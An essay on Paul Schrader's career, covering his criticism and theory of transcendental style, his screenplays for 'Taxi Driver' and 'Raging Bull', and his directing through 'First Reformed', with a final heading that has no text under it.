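# Paul Schrader: Film Critic, Screenwriter and Director

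## How did a Calvinist student become a film critic, and what did his criticism argue?

Paul Schrader (born 1946) is an American film critic, screenwriter and director. He wrote "Taxi Driver" for Martin Scorsese, co-wrote "Raging Bull", and has directed more than twenty films, including "First Reformed". He began as a critic, and scholars of film and religion still use and dispute the theory of style he developed in his mid-twenties.

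### Grand Rapids, Calvin College and Pauline Kael

Schrader grew up in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in the Christian Reformed Church, a Calvinist denomination with Dutch roots. Calvinists teach that nobody can earn salvation, which comes by grace, God's free gift to those he has chosen. Schrader (2018) recalls in *Transcendental Style in Film* that in his youth the church barred members from theatres and other "worldly amusements". At about seventeen, he slipped away from home to see his first film, Disney's "The Absent-Minded Professor", which did not impress him. "Wild in the Country", an Elvis Presley drama, affected him more. He has since said that he approaches movies intellectually because he has no adolescent memories of them.

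Schrader was expected to go on to Calvin College, the denomination's own college. Anker, in *Deliver Us from Evil*, describes a pre-seminary student who soon rebelled and by the autumn of 1967 was doing all he could to get expelled. Schrader still graduated, with a degree in philosophy and a minor in theology. He had meanwhile discovered a kind of film that a theology student could defend, which he calls the "acceptable forbidden", starting with "Through a Glass Darkly" (1961), by the Swedish director Ingmar Bergman. He helped start a campus film society, and his own list of his writings begins with reviews for the student newspaper in 1965. The second, from that December, is on "Ordet", the Danish director Carl Theodor Dreyer's film about faith and a resurrection. Dreyer later became one of the three subjects of Schrader's book.

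Schrader spent the summer before his senior year taking courses at Columbia University in New York so that he could see more films. An acquaintance in a bar there introduced him to Pauline Kael, who soon became the film critic of The New Yorker and the most influential reviewer in the country. The New Yorker's *Paul Schrader on Making and Watching Movies in the Age of Netflix* (2021) dates the meeting to 1967. Schrader told Thrift (2016), in *Paul Schrader*, that Kael informed him over dinner that he wanted to be a film critic, not a minister. She then got him into UCLA's film school and found him a reviewing job at the Los Angeles Free Press, a radical weekly with a circulation of about 100,000.

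Kael looked after a circle of younger critics, the "Paulettes", and expected something in return. Schrader remembers her phoning to say they had to support Jean-Luc Godard's "La Chinoise", after which seven or eight favourable reviews appeared besides her own. He credits her with his love of popular cinema. He says she had no interest in the spiritual side of film style, so for that he turned to the essayist Susan Sontag, whose writing on the French director Robert Bresson "jolted" him into thought.

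### The Free Press and "Easy Rider"

From late January to the end of July 1969, Schrader reviewed films for the Free Press almost every week. He praised "The Wild Bunch" for its emotional force but attacked "Easy Rider", a motorcycle film that many of the paper's readers loved. He wrote that because the film dealt with the most important issues facing America, "its superficiality is the more deplorable", a line reproduced on Rotten Tomatoes' *Paul Schrader* page.

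The evidence only partly supports the familiar story that the paper fired Schrader for that review. SFMOMA's *Hardcore* (2010), an essay on his early career, states that the Free Press hired and fired him but gives no cause. His own list dates the "Easy Rider" review to the issue of July 25 to August 1, 1969, followed by a review of "The Learning Tree" in late August and then nothing in the Free Press until a single piece in December 1970. His weekly work there therefore stopped within a month of the "Easy Rider" review, which fits the story, but the break was not immediate or permanent.

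He also took over as editor of Cinema, a serious Los Angeles film magazine, from Curtis Hanson, later the director of "L.A. Confidential", whose uncle owned it. He was the only criticism fellow in the American Film Institute's first intake. His long study of Budd Boetticher, a director of cheap and very plain westerns, appeared in Cinema in 1970 and already has theology in it. Hodsdon (2019) points out in *On Paul Schrader's "Rethinking Transcendental Style"* that Schrader compares Boetticher's lone horseman to Bresson's Joan of Arc. Each lives by a special call, and the dilemma of the westerns is one "not of works but of grace".

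### *Notes on Film Noir*

*Apuntes sobre el film noir* (2004), a Spanish translation of his most widely read essay, explains that he wrote it as programme notes for seven films at a Los Angeles festival in November 1971. Film Comment printed the essay in its spring 1972 issue. French critics had given the name "film noir" to the dark American crime pictures of the 1940s, which had received little attention from American critics.

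In *Notes on Film Noir* (1971), Schrader argues that noir is defined by tone and mood, not by a setting and type of conflict as the western is, and so is not a genre. He dates it to roughly 1941 to 1953, with a few later examples up to "Touch of Evil" in 1958. He traces it to four conditions in Hollywood: disillusionment after the war, a new taste for filming in real streets, the lighting skills of German émigrés, and the tough manner of "hardboiled" crime writers such as Raymond Chandler. He argues that the best cameramen created the noir style by lighting real locations with artificial, expressionist light, an uneasy mixture of German influence and street realism that ought to have clashed.

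He then lists noir techniques and explains how each affects a story. Slanting lines break up the frame, so no character can speak from it with authority. The actor gets no more light than the room, which makes the city look likely to outlast him. When a narrator recalls events that are already over, there is no hope of a different outcome. Schrader sees a fear of the future beneath these techniques. The noir hero lives from day to day, and when that fails, he retreats into the past.

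Schrader prefers the last phase, from 1949 to 1953, when the psychopath moved from the margin to the centre of the film, and he picks a late example, "Kiss Me Deadly" (1955), as the masterpiece. He adds that "Easy Rider" looks "naive and romantic" beside such films. His main complaint is about American critics, whom he accuses of treating films as sociology. They looked for themes, but in noir "the theme is hidden in the style". Some of his larger claims are hard to test, for instance that a noir picked at random will be better made than a random western or musical. His claim about style has held up better, and in the same months he was applying it to films with no crime in them.

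### The argument of *Transcendental Style in Film*

In the spring of 1969, the Free Press ran two successive articles by Schrader on Bresson's "Pickpocket" (1959). He sensed in the film a link between the religion he came from and the cinema he loved, "a bridge of style, not content". That year he also saw "An Autumn Afternoon", the last film of the Japanese director Yasujiro Ozu, and felt a similar pull. He thought he was too young to write a book on the subject, but he knew that nobody else was writing it and that he would soon be unable to spend a year on unpaid work. The University of California Press published his book, *Transcendental Style in Film: Ozu, Bresson, Dreyer*, in 1972.

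The book begins with the difficulty of filming the holy, which Schrader calls the Transcendent. A camera records bodies, walls and light, and the Transcendent is by definition none of these. Religious films had usually tried to get round this through subject matter such as saints, scripture and miracles, but Schrader thinks the answer has to lie in form. In his view, the realism and psychology of ordinary films stand in the way because they explain events, realism by outward causes and psychology by inward ones. He quotes the French priest and critic Amédée Ayfre, who held that once causes account for everything, nothing is sacred. A director who wants to suggest the sacred must therefore withhold the usual explanations and cues for feeling. Actors speak flatly, the camera stays still, cuts come late, and music does not direct the audience's response.

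This style, which Schrader calls transcendental, has three steps. The first, the everyday, is a flat, exact record of daily routine. The second, disparity, is a growing break between a person and that routine, or in his words "an actual or potential disunity between man and his environment". It builds to what he calls a decisive moment, an image or act that nothing in the routine explains. The third, stasis, is a still image that ends the film with the break unresolved.

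"Pickpocket" goes through all of these stages, beginning with the everyday. Michel, a young man in Paris, teaches himself to steal. Bresson films him on staircases, in cafés and at his diary, and films a theft with no more emphasis than a door. The performers are amateurs who speak almost without inflection. Often Michel writes a sentence and reads it in voice-over, and then the film shows the act he has described, so it repeats what he does without explaining why.

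Disparity arises because Michel's behaviour is too intense for this grey world. He avoids his loyal friend, his sick mother and his kind neighbour, Jeanne, because of a compulsion to steal that neither poverty nor greed explains. He goes back to stealing even after a spell of honest work, and the police catch him at a racecourse.

Jeanne visits Michel in prison. He kisses her through the bars, music rises, and his voice remarks on the strange road he had to take to reach her. This is the decisive moment, and no earlier scene has caused it in the way a plot normally leads to its ending. Bresson has given the audience little emotion for over an hour and now asks them to feel all of it at once. The viewer can find the scene absurd or accept it. The film then ends in stasis, on two faces against the bars, with Michel still a thief and still locked up. Schrader claims that a viewer who accepts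 the image accepts its captivity and its freedom together, and that this is as near as film comes to showing grace. He later borrowed the scene, and Indiana University's *Paul Schrader's Lonely Men* (2025) finds the same touch across a prison barrier in "American Gigolo" and "The Card Counter".

### Why the style should cross cultures

Bresson was a Catholic, Dreyer came from Lutheran Denmark and Ozu made family dramas for a Japanese studio. Schrader acknowledges their differences. He writes that Bresson's characters are at odds with a hostile world, while Ozu's are divided within themselves and cannot find nature there. Bresson's characters tend to meet grace in dying, whereas Ozu treats it as a way of living that is open to everyone.

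All three directors use the same sparse means to reach the same kind of final stillness. Schrader reasons that personality and culture account for the differences between their films, so they cannot also account for what the films share. He concludes that the common form comes from a tradition of sacred art, older and wider than any of the three, that Zen painting and Christian icons share. He even calls the form an expression "of the Transcendent itself". Dreyer fits less neatly than the other two, and Schrader concedes that "The Passion of Joan of Arc" (1928) mixes the style with expressionism, the distorted and emotional manner he had traced in noir.

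The argument by elimination does not rule out the possibility that directors with different beliefs might come to similar techniques because film has only so many ways to hold back emotion. Schrader left more room for that possibility in his later thinking.

### What the 2018 edition changes

After a conference panel on the book, Schrader wrote a 35-page introduction for a new edition. In it he admits that in 1972 he had little idea how the style worked on an audience. He had supposed that the mind would break free to another plane under the pressure of a disparity it could not bear. He turns for a better account to the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who wrote two books on cinema in the 1980s.

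Deleuze distinguishes the movement-image, in which editing follows action, from the time-image, in which it does not. A cut from a man leaving one room to him entering the next is a movement-image, while a shot that stays on the empty door after he leaves is a time-image. Schrader argues that viewers automatically complete an action that a film leaves unfinished, and that when a shot continues after the action has ended, they keep working, drawing on their own memories and associations. He therefore treats boredom as a tool. Deleuze had read some of Schrader's work first. In a January 1984 seminar, which Purdue University (2022) has published in English, he mentions the American critic and his book, though he is vague about its title.

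The other new figure is the Russian director Andrei Tarkovsky. Schrader writes that Ozu and Bresson used time to produce a spiritual effect, while Tarkovsky made time itself the subject. In the opening of "Nostalghia" (1983), a car crosses a foggy landscape and leaves the frame, and the shot continues. Schrader sees this as the point where transcendental style turns into slow cinema, the present-day festival films with little plot and very long takes. He draws the later directors as particles escaping from a nucleus of narrative. Sabzian's *Revised Edition of Paul Schrader's Transcendental Style in Film* describes the three directions they take, towards the surveillance camera and plain recording, towards the art gallery, and towards the mandala, or meditation.

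This demotes the style somewhat, from a form that had seemed timeless in 1972 to a "way station" between Italian neorealism (the street-level films of the 1940s) and surveillance video. Schrader counts only eight film-makers since the late 1980s who have used it exclusively. Hodsdon reasonably doubts the chronology. Deleuze said he was not writing a history of cinema, and the Japanese director Kenji Mizoguchi was making films in long takes by 1939, before the war that is supposed to mark the change. Schrader could still be right about how a held shot affects a viewer even if the chronology is wrong.

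### Was Ozu a Zen artist?

The most damaging objection concerns Ozu, because Schrader's claim about cultures depends on him. Schrader describes Zen as the essence of Japanese art and credits Ozu and Bresson with a "common desire" to express the Transcendent. David Bordwell, an American scholar who published a detailed study of Ozu in 1988, looked for signs that the director was a devout Buddhist or had a keen interest in Zen and found none. Bordwell relates the films to Japanese popular culture instead, and other close studies show how much Ozu took from Hollywood editing before he developed his own system. Ozu once said of foreign critics, "They don't understand – that's why they say it's Zen." If Bordwell is right, Ozu's films could resemble Bresson's without a shared sacred tradition.

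Schrader's best reply is in the 1972 book, where he says that no facts about Ozu's private life can explain the pauses in his films, which are shots of empty rooms and objects between scenes. A form can affect an audience whatever its maker believed. The 2018 introduction strengthens this defence by locating the effect in the viewer's perception, so that it does not depend on Ozu having intended anything religious. But to defend himself this way, Schrader has to give up the "common desire", and with it the inference that three like-minded artists shared a single source.

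The British critic Robin Wood agrees with Schrader that Ozu puts the audience at a contemplative distance, but he thinks they contemplate ordinary social life, along with time and death, rather than an eternal mystery. Deleuze likewise explains Ozu's still shots without appealing to the Transcendent. Schrader considers such readings accurate as far as they go but "finally inadequate". The three steps cannot settle the disagreement, because a viewer can follow all of them and still see the last image as a picture of this world.

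## How did he come to write "Taxi Driver" and "Raging Bull", and how do the scripts work?

### From reviewing to "The Yakuza"

Schrader's career as a regular critic ended when he turned down a reviewing job. One Christmas, when he had finished his book but not yet published it, Pauline Kael lined up a post for him at a newspaper in Seattle or Chicago. In *Screen Writer*, a long 1976 interview in Film Comment, he recalls asking for two weeks to decide, because he would always regret having lived in California for four years without trying to write a script. She wanted an answer at once, so he said no, and they barely spoke for almost a year.

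His first attempt was "Pipeliner", in which a dying man returns to northern Michigan in search of sympathy and harms everyone close to him. Schrader graphed the ninety minutes with a curve for each character, so that one was always rising as another fell. He also tried to put the transcendental style into an American setting. He spent a year in meetings without raising the money, but he learned from them how to sell a story, and the script got him an agent, Michael Hamilburg.

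He wrote "Taxi Driver" next, left it with Hamilburg and drifted around the country for half a year. The first script he sold was a later one, "The Yakuza". It grew out of a letter from his brother Leonard, who had been watching Japanese gangster films in which a man may cut off his own finger to atone for a wrong. The brothers imagined an American who returns to Japan after having been part of the occupation, gets drawn into the gangsters' world and makes the same sacrifice. They spent two months watching such films at a Los Angeles cinema and wrote the script between Thanksgiving and Christmas. It sold for $325,000 after a bidding war.

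The film, released in 1974, lost money. Its director, Sydney Pollack, wanted a softer hero, and when Schrader could not write one, Pollack brought in Robert Towne, the writer of "Chinatown". Schrader went to arbitration to keep Towne's name off the credits and lost. He later conceded that the decision was probably right. He thought that he had written a violent film about duty and that Pollack had directed a romance between two cultures, so the film satisfied neither audience.

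The sale brought him more work but no more control over his scripts. He and the director Brian De Palma devised the story for "Obsession" (1976), in which a widower falls in love with his dead wife's double, and Schrader wrote the script. According to SFMOMA, De Palma altered it considerably, and Schrader disowned both that film and "Rolling Thunder" (1977), which he had once expected to direct. Steven Spielberg called Schrader's early draft of "Close Encounters of the Third Kind" "terribly guilt-ridden" and chose something lighter.

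### Where "Taxi Driver" came from

Schrader conceived "Taxi Driver" in 1972, when "Pipeliner" was falling through and he had no money or home. He had been driving around Los Angeles night after night, and it struck him that a taxi driver lives the same way, always among people but without a friend. He has called the cab a "metal coffin" ever since. In *Martin Scorsese and Paul Schrader* (Balfour, 2012), a conversation between the two men, he says he felt he had to write the character so that he would not become him. He told Film Comment that the script took about fifteen days, but in *Transformation in Art* (Konow and Mercurio) he says he wrote a couple of drafts in ten days.

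Harry Chapin's song "Taxi", in which an old girlfriend gets into the driver's cab, helped inspire "Taxi Driver", as did Arthur Bremer's shooting of George Wallace, who was running for president. Bremer's diary is often listed among the film's sources, but Schrader denies using it. He says he registered the script before the diary came out, and afterwards resisted using its best lines because Bremer might sue. The risk of a lawsuit gave him a reason to deny the diary's influence, but he hardly needed it when he had Bresson's films and many novels to draw on.

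Before writing "Taxi Driver", Schrader reread Jean-Paul Sartre's "Nausea". He also names Dostoevsky's "Notes from Underground" and Albert Camus's "The Stranger" as influences. His film models were Robert Bresson's "Pickpocket" and prison film "A Man Escaped", and Louis Malle's "Le Feu Follet". He saw the same figure in all these works, a solitary man whose real question is whether he should exist.

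Schrader wanted to move this man to America, where he thought the character would become ignorant. Unlike the European hero, Travis Bickle, the taxi driver, doesn't know what his problem is, so he turns his wish to die against other people. A character in "The Yakuza" says more bluntly that a Japanese man who cracks up closes the window and kills himself, while an American opens it and kills somebody else. This is doubtful as a generalization about the two countries, but it describes the plot of "Taxi Driver" very well.

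### How the script is built

Travis is a Vietnam veteran who cannot sleep and takes a night shift driving a cab in New York. The job lets Schrader plausibly put both a senator and a child prostitute in Travis's back seat. It also gives the film its title, which has no article for the same reason that "Pickpocket" has none, to make it an anonymous label that does not describe the man.

The diary comes from Bresson too. The audience watches Travis write and hears him read the entries, and Schrader specified the cuts to the diary page. Travis reports his days and his disgust with the city in detail, but he doesn't know what is wrong with him. His breakfast of bread, milk and apricot brandy is a version of the bread and wine that the dying hero lives on in Bresson's "Diary of a Country Priest". Schrader was thinking of the thief practicing in "Pickpocket" when he had Travis try on his new guns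 in front of a mirror.

Travis's relationships with Betsy and Iris drive the plot. Betsy works on Senator Palantine's presidential campaign, and Travis loses her by taking her to a pornographic film. Iris is a twelve-year-old prostitute whom he decides to rescue. Each answers to an older man, Betsy to Palantine and Iris to her pimp, Sport. Schrader regards both men as substitute fathers whom Travis believes he must destroy to be free.

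After Betsy rejects him, Travis buys guns, trains his body and goes to a rally to shoot Palantine. Secret Service agents spot him and he runs. That evening he goes to the brothel and kills Sport and two other men. Schrader told Film Comment that he engineered this turn by bringing the audience right up to the act that would end all sympathy for Travis, building the pressure, and then breaking away.

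The ironic ending depends on this change of target. Travis tries to shoot himself but has no bullets left. The newspapers make him a hero, though they would have called him an assassin if he had killed the senator that day. Iris's parents write to thank him, and Betsy gets into his cab, as the girlfriend does in Chapin's song. As he drives on, something in his mirror briefly disturbs him. Schrader does not think the killing has cured Travis and expects the cycle to repeat.

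"Taxi Driver" was the first full version of what Schrader calls the "man in a room" story. Its hero is a solitary man defined by his job, who often keeps a diary and moves towards violence or grace. Schrader told Balfour that when he saw "Pickpocket" as a critic, he thought he could make a film like that, about a man who writes in his room, goes out and comes back. He later directed several more of these stories, each about a man with a different occupation.

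The first two steps of the transcendental style are easy to find in "Taxi Driver", which shows the flat routine of the night shift and a man increasingly at odds with it. The third step, stillness, is harder to find. Bresson's films end in it, but Schrader compares his own heroes to lightning rods that gather charge until they have to explode. In 1976 he insisted that any likeness between his criticism and his scripts was coincidental, because criticism had been sacred work for him and screenwriting was profane. That is hard to accept, since he listed his debts to Bresson in the same interview.

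### From script to film

De Palma told Martin Scorsese about the script. The producers Michael and Julia Phillips had optioned it and might have made it with the director Robert Mulligan and the actor Jeff Bridges. Then they and Schrader saw a rough cut of Scorsese's "Mean Streets" and decided to wait for him and its star, Robert De Niro. De Niro took about $35,000 when he had an offer of half a million for another film. The budget was $1.3 million and later rose to $1.9 million. Schrader says that at that price the studio put nothing of its own into the film.

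Schrader describes "Taxi Driver" as a cold Protestant script that Scorsese directed as a Catholic film, full of heat and crowds. De Niro made Travis more erratic than he is in the script, where he descends into madness more steadily. De Niro also improvised the talk to the mirror, which Schrader considers the best thing in the film. Scorsese apologised for cutting some of the speeches about loneliness, but when Schrader watched the finished film, he decided that nobody needed them because the yellow cab conveyed loneliness every time it appeared.

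"Taxi Driver" opened in February 1976, earned about $29 million and won the Palme d'Or, the top prize at Cannes. The Academy nominated it for four Oscars, including Best Picture, but not for its screenplay. The critics Farber and Patterson, in *The Power & the Gory*, thought it had "a lot of negative aspects" but admired De Niro, especially in his quiet scenes.

### Does "Taxi Driver" flatter its hero?

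"Taxi Driver" tells its story from the point of view of a violent, racist man for nearly two hours, and at the end almost everyone thanks him. Concern that this flatters him grew in 1981, when John Hinckley, who was obsessed with the film, shot President Reagan.

Schrader had by then defended "Taxi Driver" to students at the American Film Institute, in remarks from the spring of 1976 printed in American Film. He said that earlier films about men like Travis had always included a second point of view, such as the policeman's in "White Heat", but "Taxi Driver" does not. Except for a fellow driver, viewers see black New Yorkers only as Travis sees them, and "are given no alternative view of reality". He added that a writer's job includes exploring his own worst impulses, racism among them. He told Film Comment that Travis should be understood but not tolerated, and that in life such a man ought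 to be executed. When the interviewer asked why Travis then survives, Schrader admitted that he had no real answer, except that the force Travis represents is still alive.

Schrader's defence explains why the picture of the city is distorted, but a viewer who already shares Travis's opinions will not notice the distortion. When the film does present other people's views of Travis, in the press cuttings and the parents' letter, they are admiring, and the irony works only for viewers who remember the rally. The defence is weakest on race. When Betsy walks out of the cinema, anyone can see how badly Travis has misjudged her, but no scene shows so plainly that he is wrong about black people. Schrader does criticise Travis in "Taxi Driver", but he left much of the criticism to the audience.

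### Who wrote "Raging Bull"?

"Raging Bull" (1980) began with De Niro, who gave Scorsese the memoir of Jake La Motta, a former middleweight champion, and pressed him for years to film it. Paul Schrader and Mardik Martin share the screen credit, but four people shaped the script.

Martin, who had worked with Scorsese on "Mean Streets", was the first writer on "Raging Bull". He thought the memoir was largely invented and, as the Writers Guild Foundation recounts, complained that films had told the story of a fighter with brother, wife and mob trouble a hundred times. SlashFilm's *The Reason Martin Scorsese Nearly Didn't Make Raging Bull* quotes Martin describing an image that did interest Scorsese, of blood from the boxer's nose spattering the furs and dinner jackets in the front row. According to Hayes, in *The Heritage and Legacy of Raging Bull*, Martin spent two years on research and drafts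 that satisfied nobody, including him. Everyone in the story was still alive and had a different version of it. In Cinephilia & Beyond's *Scorsese On the Ropes*, Martin recalls that Schrader sent someone to collect the research and all three versions of the script, and that he wished the man luck.

Schrader's main change was to build the film around Jake's brother Joey, whom the memoir leaves out. He interviewed Joey and Jake's former wife, Vickie, and worked out an unspoken contract between the brothers, both of whom had boxed. Jake would take the beatings and the fame. Joey, the better talker, would manage him and get the girls, and they would split the money. The bargain is bound to fail, and in the film it does when Jake convinces himself that Joey has slept with Vickie.

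Schrader probably exaggerated when he told Konow and Mercurio that "there was no Joey La Motta" before he arrived. According to BFI notes (2022), Joe Pesci at first turned the part down because the brother had so little to do. Scorsese and De Niro came back some weeks later with Schrader's rewrite, in which the role was much larger. Martin's complaint about brother stories also suggests that a brother was already in the script. According to dicinema.it, Schrader merged Peter Savage, Jake's friend and co-author, into the character.

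Scorsese also credits Schrader with the structure, which opens on La Motta's stage act and links it to his first defeat. In Schrader and Martin's screenplay for *Raging Bull*, an overweight, 42-year-old La Motta shadow-boxes in a tuxedo in a New York dressing room in 1964. The audience knows from the start how he will end up, so his wins in the ring give them little hope for him. Schrader had described the same effect in his essay on film noir.

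For the climax of "Raging Bull", Schrader wrote a monologue of two or three pages that returned to his figure of the man in a room. La Motta, alone in a jail cell, tries to masturbate while picturing the women he has known. He remembers how he treated them, fails, blames his hand and smashes it against the wall. Scorsese found the monologue beautiful on paper but could not see how to shoot it. The finished film drops it but keeps the cell and the despair, with La Motta crying out that he is not an animal.

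Scorsese and De Niro then spent about three weeks on St Martin going through every scene. They reduced the gangsters' part, cut the brothers' father and wrote the ending, in which La Motta recites a speech from "On the Waterfront" to his dressing-room mirror. The script dealer WalterFilm lists a draft dated 1 February 1979 as the work of "M.S." and "R.D.N.", but neither man took a writing credit. The story of the two brothers is therefore mainly Schrader's work, though much of their dialogue probably isn't his.

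### The other scripts for Scorsese

For "The Last Temptation of Christ" (1988), Schrader had to reduce a 600-page novel by Nikos Kazantzakis to a script of about 110 pages. He listed the 400 or 500 things that happen in the book and ticked each one that served the exposition, a secondary theme or the personal problem he had found in it. He kept the fifty with the most ticks and threw out most of the rest.

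By the late 1990s Schrader and Scorsese had long since agreed to stop working together and stay friends, because their egos kept clashing. Then, over dinner, Scorsese reluctantly raised "Bringing Out the Dead" (1999). It follows a New York paramedic who, much like Travis, drives at night and is losing his mind, but who is trying to save lives. Schrader wrote the script after that dinner and one ten-minute phone call. He removed many of the novel's religious references because he expected the script to be religious anyway.

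### Problem, metaphor, plot

Schrader teaches screenwriting in five steps. The writer starts with a personal problem, finds a metaphor for it, works out a plot, tells the story aloud and then outlines it. For "Taxi Driver" the problem was loneliness and the metaphor was the cab. He warns against starting from a plot, because it is hard to add a theme afterwards. No Film School (2018) reports that his students may not write a page of script for the first four weeks, which he jokingly calls group therapy.

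Schrader tests a story by telling it to almost anyone. He ignores their opinions, since people are polite, but watches their eyes and how they sit. If their attention drifts, he changes something on the spot. He says a story that holds a listener for 45 minutes is a film, and if it doesn't, he has lost an evening instead of four months. He outlines the script only after this test, then writes it fast enough that writing feels something like watching the film. By then he knows roughly what will happen on page 75.

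Schrader gives dialogue little weight. He thinks a script needs at most five great lines, and the rest should be ordinary. Suppose the audience expects a divorced couple to meet again at a fountain. If they run into each other in a supermarket a minute earlier instead, they can go home and talk only about the coffee, and every remark will carry meaning.

"Taxi Driver", the example he always uses, fits only part of this method. He says he wrote the script in a rush, almost complete, with no thought of selling it, and he doesn't mention a listener or an outline. The later steps look more like lessons from the year he spent pitching "Pipeliner" and from selling "The Yakuza". They help a writer test whether a story will hold an audience, but the problem and the metaphor have to come from the writer's own life.

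## What has he made as a director, and why is "First Reformed" the turning point?

### The films from "Blue Collar" to "Affliction"

By the end of 1977, other people had softened or rewritten four of Schrader's scripts. The success of "Taxi Driver" let him direct the next one himself. In "Blue Collar" (1978), which he wrote with his brother Leonard, three Detroit car workers rob their union's safe and find little money but a record of illegal loans, which they use to try to blackmail the union. The union deals with the men one at a time until they turn on each other. The film ends on a freeze-frame of two of them, one black and one white, about to fight. The image resembles the stasis described in Schrader's theory, but a voice-over explains the politics of the quarrel.

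For "Hardcore" (1979), Schrader returned to Grand Rapids. George C. Scott plays a Calvinist businessman who searches California for his daughter after she turns up in a pornographic film. At an airport, he patiently explains predestination to the young prostitute who is helping him, and she decides that he is stranger than she is. In "American Gigolo" (1980), Richard Gere plays Julian Kay, a Los Angeles escort who is framed for murder. Schrader borrowed the ending of "Pickpocket" but not its plain style, and filled the screen with Kay's clothes and car.

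"Mishima: A Life in Four Chapters" (1985), a much more ambitious film, is about the Japanese novelist Yukio Mishima, who killed himself in 1970 after failing to rouse a garrison of soldiers to revolt. Schrader cuts between Mishima's last day, black-and-white scenes from his past, and episodes from his novels, performed on brightly coloured stage sets. The film won a prize at Cannes for its artistic contribution.

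The solitary man with a diary comes back in "Light Sleeper" (1992), which Schrader later called his most personal film. Willem Dafoe plays him as a drug courier whose boss is leaving the trade. In "Affliction" (1997), based on a novel by Russell Banks, a small-town policeman falls apart while trying to prove that a hunting accident was murder. James Coburn won an Oscar for playing the policeman's brutal father.

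In these twenty years Schrader often borrowed Bresson's characters and endings, but he filmed them in whatever style suited the story. He had not yet made a film in the transcendental style he had written a book about.

### Two films taken from him

El Contraplano's *THE BASICS OF PHILOSOPHY. El Schrader más básico* (2026), a Spanish review of his latest film, describes a long uneven stretch after "Affliction". For part of that time, Schrader lacked final cut, the contractual right to decide which version of a film is released.

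The first film was a prequel to "The Exorcist" for Morgan Creek Productions. Schrader concentrated on a priest who had lost his faith during the war. Morgan Creek and Warner Bros. intensely disliked the result, so they fired him and had another director, Renny Harlin, reshoot nearly all of it. The two companies spent more than $80 million, and Harlin's version, "Exorcist: The Beginning" (2004), took only $41 million in the United States. Critics and film enthusiasts were so curious about Schrader's version that Warner Bros. released it in 2005 as "Dominion: Prequel to the Exorcist". It played on 110 screens and earned $251,000. Critics preferred it to Harlin's film, though most of them did not like it much either.

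After 2008 Schrader spent about five years failing to raise money for another feature. He then made "The Canyons" (2013), a thriller about jealous young people on the edge of the film business, for $250,000, some of it raised from the public on Kickstarter. Bret Easton Ellis wrote the script, and Lindsay Lohan starred opposite James Deen, a pornographic film actor. The film got poor reviews and took in just $56,000 in cinemas, but later found viewers through video on demand. The film also showed Schrader that he could work without a studio.

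His next film, "Dying of the Light" (2014), had a bigger star and more investors to satisfy. Nicolas Cage plays an intelligence agent who hunts an old enemy as his dementia worsens. The producers took over the editing and refused Schrader final cut. He and his actors protested by posing in T-shirts printed with the contract clause that forbade them to criticise the film. Schrader later re-edited the material into a stranger film, "Dark", which critics liked better. By the time he and Cage made the crime film "Dog Eat Dog" (2016), he had secured final cut.

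### "First Reformed": the story and its sources

Ernst Toller, played by Ethan Hawke, is the minister of First Reformed, a 250-year-old church in upstate New York that attracts more tourists than worshippers. A nearby megachurch, Abundant Life, owns it. Toller is a former military chaplain who encouraged his son to enlist, and the son died in Iraq. He drinks heavily, and his doctor suspects stomach cancer. Toller has decided to keep a diary for a year and then destroy it.

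A pregnant parishioner, Mary, asks Toller to counsel her husband, Michael, an environmentalist who doesn't want a child to grow up on a ruined planet. Toller argues with him for most of an afternoon and writes afterwards that he found it exhilarating. Mary then discovers a suicide vest in the garage. Toller takes it away, and just before the two men are due to meet again, Michael shoots himself.

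Toller keeps the vest, reads through Michael's laptop, and gradually comes to share the dead man's despair. One of the big polluters he reads about is Edward Balq, an industrialist whose money supports Abundant Life. Balq will attend the service for First Reformed's 250th anniversary, and Toller decides to wear the vest to it.

Much of this plot comes from Ingmar Bergman's "Winter Light" (1963). In that film, a pregnant woman brings her husband, who is terrified of nuclear war, to a pastor who no longer believes. The pastor talks mostly about himself, and the man then shoots himself. Schrader replaced nuclear war with climate change. He also kept the woman whose devotion the pastor cruelly rejects, making her a choir director named Esther. The pastor's diary and diseased stomach come from Bresson's "Diary of a Country Priest".

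Toller also resembles Travis Bickle. Both men secretly prepare to kill a public figure, then change their plan at the last minute. Travis kills other people instead, while Toller hurts himself.

### How the film applies the theory of 1972

Schrader borrowed the plot of "First Reformed", as he had borrowed others for forty years, but its form was new for him and makes the film a turning point. He shot it in the nearly square 1.33:1 frame of old films, an idea he got from "Ida" (2013), Paweł Pawlikowski's black-and-white film about a young Polish nun. He said this shape "drives the vertical lines" and so shows more of the human body. It also removes the space at the sides where a wider frame would show scenery or other people, so Toller looks shut in even outdoors.

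For most of the film the camera doesn't move. It shows the white church and Toller's sparsely furnished house straight on. Some shots begin before anyone has come in or continue after everyone has left, like the held shots Schrader discusses in his 2018 introduction. He also leaves long stretches without music, and the score, by the composer Lustmord, is a low electronic drone with no melody.

"First Reformed" clearly follows the first two steps of the transcendental style. Toller's chores, his sermons to a handful of people and his diary make up the everyday, and his growing horror at the world is the disparity. But Schrader explains that horror far more fully than the theory allows. Unlike the thief in "Pickpocket", Toller has a dead son, a drink problem, probably cancer and a well-documented case against a polluter, and together these could explain his plan. Hawke's performance is restrained,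 but it still shows Toller's pain, which Bresson's amateur actors would not have done.

Schrader breaks his rules most openly when Mary comes to Toller's house at night. She describes a rite that she and Michael used to perform, in which she lay on top of him, fully clothed, and they breathed together. Toller agrees to take Michael's place. They rise off the floor and float over mountains and sea, until the view turns to burning tyres and stripped forest. Bresson would never have shown this. The scene is closer to the work of Andrei Tarkovsky, whose film "The Sacrifice" also has a levitating couple. The flight gets much of its force from the stillness of the camera before it.

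### The disputed ending

Toller begs Mary to stay away from the anniversary service. When he sees her walk into the church, he takes off the vest, wraps barbed wire around his bare body under his white robe, and fills a glass with drain cleaner. Mary appears in the room. He drops the glass and they kiss, while the camera circles them and Esther's hymn continues from the church. The screen goes black in the middle of the hymn.

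On the simplest reading, Mary has come to look for Toller and her love saves his life. On the other, he has drunk the poison and is imagining her as he dies. Some support for the second reading comes from the fact that the head of Abundant Life has just failed to get through the locked door, while Mary doesn't explain how she got in or seem surprised by the blood on the robe. Schrader has said he made the ending ambiguous on purpose. In an early draft Toller drank the drain cleaner and died, which would have followed Bresson's "Diary of a Country Priest". The filmed version is closer to Dreyer's "Ordet", in which a dead woman comes back to life and kisses her husband.

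A viewer may reasonably complain that nothing in the story prepares for this passion, and that Mary exists at this point mainly to rescue a man. Schrader's theory calls for a decisive moment of just this kind, which answers the first complaint but not the second. The film also leaves out the theory's third step. It stops while the camera is still whirling round the couple, so the audience must decide what to believe without a final image to contemplate. Schrader abandoned his theory at the most important point, the ending, after following it closely for most of the film.

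### What changed afterwards

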